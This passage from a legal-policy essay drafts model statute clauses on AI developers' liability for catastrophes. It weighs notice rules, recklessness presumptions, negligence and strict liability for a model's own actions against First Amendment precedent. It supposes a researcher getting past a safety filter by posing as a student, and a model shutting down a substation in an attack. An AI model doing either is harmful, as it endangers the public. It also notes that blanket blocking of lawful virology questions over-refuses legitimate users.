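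The Act makes knowledge easy to prove, but it also gives platforms a strong reason to remove lawful pictures. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith if the circumstances made it look unlawful. If keeping a picture online earns the platform a hypothetical 10 cents and leaving up an unlawful one always costs it the maximum fine, it would profit on average from keeping the picture only if the chance that it is unlawful is below 1 in 530,000. The actual incentive to remove pictures is weaker, because the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply" and the commission will not discover every violation. Even so, the law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to err on the side of removal unless the content is clearly lawful.

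EFF, a digital-rights group, predicts that platforms will rely on automated filters, and complains that the Act has no safeguards against bad-faith removal requests. Gizmodo reports that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the sharing of intimate images without consent, also objected to the lack of protection against fake complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes critics' further objection that the person who posted a lawful picture has no way to challenge its removal.

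In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Kenneth Zeran argued that an internet company should be liable for defamatory messages once it had notice of them. The Fourth Circuit held that section 230 barred his claim, partly because liability on notice would give companies an incentive to delete any message somebody complained about, whether or not it was defamatory.

Over-removal could be worse for AI models than for platforms, because a platform removes one picture while a developer blocks a type of question. Suppose the researcher got past the filter by posing as a virology student. Repairing the filter might take weeks, but the developer could block all questions about virology in an afternoon. If 1 in 10,000 of those questions comes from a would-be attacker, the block stops 9,999 lawful questions for each dangerous one.

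For this reason, the model clause does not require the developer to remove anything. A notice establishes only awareness, and the developer can still argue that it was reasonable to leave the model running while repairing the filter. The deadline is also longer than 48 hours, because checking whether a model's laboratory advice would work takes longer than reviewing an image.

A clause that treats a developer as aware of a report sent to it still has two weaknesses. Notice does little good if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers. The clause would also apply when the report went to an inbox that nobody reads, but *Counterman* requires real awareness, at least for threats. A safer clause would make the report strong evidence of awareness and let the developer show that nobody responsible had seen it.

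### A presumption of recklessness

Many developers publish safety frameworks that describe which results would make them delay a release. A company that promised to delay and then did not has some explaining to do. The fourth version adds:

> *If a developer releases a model in breach of its own safety framework, a court must presume that it was reckless unless it proves otherwise.*

The families could now rely on two documents, the framework and the test results. They would no longer need to know what the executives were thinking, because the developer would have to prove that the executives were not reckless.

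The main constitutional obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), which Justice Brennan wrote a year before *Smith*. California gave veterans a property-tax exemption but denied it to anyone who advocated overthrowing the government by force. Applicants had to sign an oath that they did not advocate this. Several World War II veterans crossed out the oath, and tax assessors denied them the exemption.

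California's highest court had interpreted the rule to cover only speech that the state could punish as a crime. Brennan assumed that this narrow rule was valid but objected to the procedure. An assessor could reject even a signed oath, and the veteran then had to prove in court that he had not advocated revolution. Brennan wrote that someone who must prove that his speech is lawful "must steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than someone whose accuser must prove it unlawful. The Court held that the state had to bear the burden of proof.

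In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the same passage to explain why a mental-state requirement reduces the chilling effect. A presumption that makes developers disprove recklessness would remove part of that protection. *Speiser* concerned a tax, but its reasoning also applies to private lawsuits. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Court held that a private person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove that the story was false, rejecting Pennsylvania's requirement that the newspaper prove it was true.

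Brennan allowed some presumptions. Quoting an earlier case, he accepted that a criminal defendant may have to offer an explanation once the state has "proved enough to make it just". The earlier case also allowed courts to consider which side has better access to the facts. A developer knows far more than the families about why it ignored its framework, and the breach suggests that it understood the danger. These are much stronger grounds for a presumption than a veteran's refusal to sign an oath.

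The presumption would still be safer if it required the developer only to produce evidence, and left the families to persuade the jury. Suppose an executive who skipped a second round of tests that the framework required has since died, and the only surviving evidence of what she believed is an e-mail in which her staff told her that the first round had covered the same dangers. The developer would probably lose if it had to persuade the jury and the jurors could not decide whether she had believed her staff. If it only had to produce evidence, the e-mail would be enough to end the presumption, and an undecided jury would have to find for the developer.

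*Speiser* matters much less if a model's own actions cause the harm. Justice Brennan distinguished cases about oaths for union officers and public employees because the laws in those cases were not aimed directly at speech. A presumption about agents that break into computers would be even less directly aimed at speech.

The worst practical problem is that a developer can avoid the presumption by promising less. A company that wrote "we will delay release if more than 1 in 1,000 disguised attempts succeeds" could breach its framework, but one that promised to "take appropriate measures" could hardly breach its own. The law could require every framework to include measurable limits, but developers would then choose lenient ones unless the state set the limits itself. Requiring a company to state its limits could also revive the compelled-speech objection.

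### Negligence for compensation, recklessness for punishment

The fifth version changes what victims must prove to receive compensation:

> *A developer that negligently causes or enables a catastrophe must compensate the victims. It owes punitive damages only if it was reckless.*

The division comes from *Gertz*. With this clause, the families could win compensation even if the manager had held back the memo or the developer had skipped tests that a reasonable company would have run.

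A negligence standard would also weaken the incentive not to test. Take the earlier example of the $1 million test and the $20 million precaution, and suppose that victims can prove negligence 70% of the time if the company never tested, 90% if it tested and did nothing, and 10% if it bought the precaution. Ignoring punitive damages, the company's expected costs are:

| What the company does | Recklessness rule | Negligence rule |
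|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $20 million | $70 million |
| Tests and does nothing | $61 million | $91 million |
| Tests and buys the precaution | $23.5 million | $26 million |

Under the negligence rule, testing and buying the precaution becomes the cheapest choice, costing $44 million less than not testing. The new probabilities are invented, like the old ones, but the direction of the change makes sense because a company that should have tested cannot defend itself against a negligence claim by saying it didn't know.

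This version carries the largest constitutional risk so far. If a model's answers are protected speech, the developer would cite *Counterman*. The state would reply that the victims of an attack are private people with real losses, like the plaintiffs *Gertz* allowed to recover for negligence. That argument is reasonable, but *Gertz* concerned false statements, which have no constitutional value of their own, while the pathogen instructions are accurate. In Mckesson's case, Fifth Circuit judges disagreed about whether negligence is enough, so a legislature that applied that standard to a model's answers could not be sure that courts would uphold the law.

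### Splitting the statute by what the model does

The legislature could avoid most of that gamble by using different standards for what a model does and what it tells people:

> *If a model's own actions cause a catastrophe, the developer must compensate the victims, whatever it knew. If a model contributes only by giving someone information, the developer is liable only if it was reckless.*

SB 3444 nearly drew this distinction by listing weapons attacks separately from a model's own crimes, but it gave the developer the same immunity for both. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), California has addressed part of the problem with a rule, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims there must still prove every element of their claim.

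Under the split statute, victims of a computer break-in by an AI agent would not have to prove the company's state of mind. The First Amendment risk is small, because a law against breaking into computers does not depend on what a model says. A legislature that considers strict liability too harsh could require negligence for the model's actions instead, and the First Amendment risk would hardly change.

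Deciding what counts as an action is difficult. Suppose a user wants to cut off a city's electricity, and a model explains how to attack the control systems of three substations. The user then shuts down two of them himself, while the model logs into the third and shuts it down. The power failure kills 150 people.

If any one working substation would have kept the city's power on, the model's action was a necessary cause of all 150 deaths. The developer should be strictly liable for all of them, even though the user did most of the work. If each substation instead served a different district, and 40 people died in the one that the model cut off, strict liability should cover those 40 deaths. The families of the other 110 would have to prove recklessness, because those deaths resulted from the explanation and the user's own actions.

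Dividing the damages in this way also makes the law easier to defend. In *Claiborne Hardware*, the Supreme Court held that the merchants could recover only losses caused by violence, not those caused by the peaceful part of the boycott. A developer would have a good objection if a state used a model's minor role in an attack to impose strict liability for everything the model had explained. The statute should, however, count all 150 deaths toward the catastrophe threshold of 100. Otherwise the 40 families' claims would fall short of it.

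Variations on the case show where the line would be.

| What the model does | What the families must prove about the developer |
|---|---|
| Explains the attack, and the user carries it out | Recklessness |
| Writes a program that the user copies and runs | Recklessness, though a court might allow a lower standard for code |
| Writes the program and runs it after the user clicks "approve" | Nothing about its state of mind |
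| Explains the attack and books the user a hotel room | Recklessness, if the booking made no difference to the attack |

The program could be identical in the second and third rows. A developer might therefore add an approval button to every action and argue that the user, not the model, acted. The statute should provide that a model acts when it operates a computer, an account or a machine, even if a person approved the step.

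### The final clause

The final version uses negligence nowhere, because strict liability is available for a model's actions and negligence is too risky for its answers. It keeps the other provisions in their safer forms:

> 1. *Before releasing a model, a developer must test whether it can materially help someone cause a catastrophe. The person who approves the release must read and sign the factual results.*
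> 2. *A developer must compensate the victims of a catastrophe to the extent that its model's own actions caused their losses, whatever the developer knew. A model acts when it operates a computer, an account or a machine, even if a person approved the step.*
> 3. *If a model materially enables a catastrophe by giving someone information that was not already public, the developer is liable for the resulting losses only if it recklessly disregarded the risk of a catastrophe.*
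> 4. *A signed report with enough detail to reproduce a dangerous result is evidence that the developer was aware of it seven days after receipt. The developer may show that nobody responsible had seen the report.*
> 5. *If a developer breached a safeguard in its own framework against that kind of harm, a jury may infer recklessness unless the developer produces evidence to the contrary. The victims must still persuade the jury.*
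> 6. *Punitive damages always require recklessness.*

Developers would focus their First Amendment challenge on the third paragraph, which could face strict scrutiny. Excluding public information and requiring both recklessness and an actual catastrophe would help the state show that the law is narrow. But a judge who followed *Rice* closely might still require proof that the developer intended to help an attacker.

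The clause also doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk is "substantial", although it directs courts to consider the size of the possible harm. Legislators could set a threshold such as 1 in 10,000, but estimates of that probability are too unreliable for a jury to apply it, and developers would have a reason to produce estimates just below the threshold.

Companies that publish their models' weights would object to strict liability for what the models do. A stranger can download the weights, remove the safeguards and direct the model to attack a power grid, and the company could not stop him. The legislature could excuse a developer if someone else's changes made the attack possible. That would be fairer to the developer, but many victims could then sue only the attacker, who is unlikely to be able to pay them.

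Victims' advocates would object that the third paragraph still leaves some families without compensation. If the developer in the pathogen case had run every required test, found no problem and received no warnings, the families would have no claim under the clause, even if better tests would have revealed the danger. They could still sue for negligence under ordinary tort law, since the statute preserves their other claims, but the developer would argue that the First Amendment bars such a suit over its model's output.
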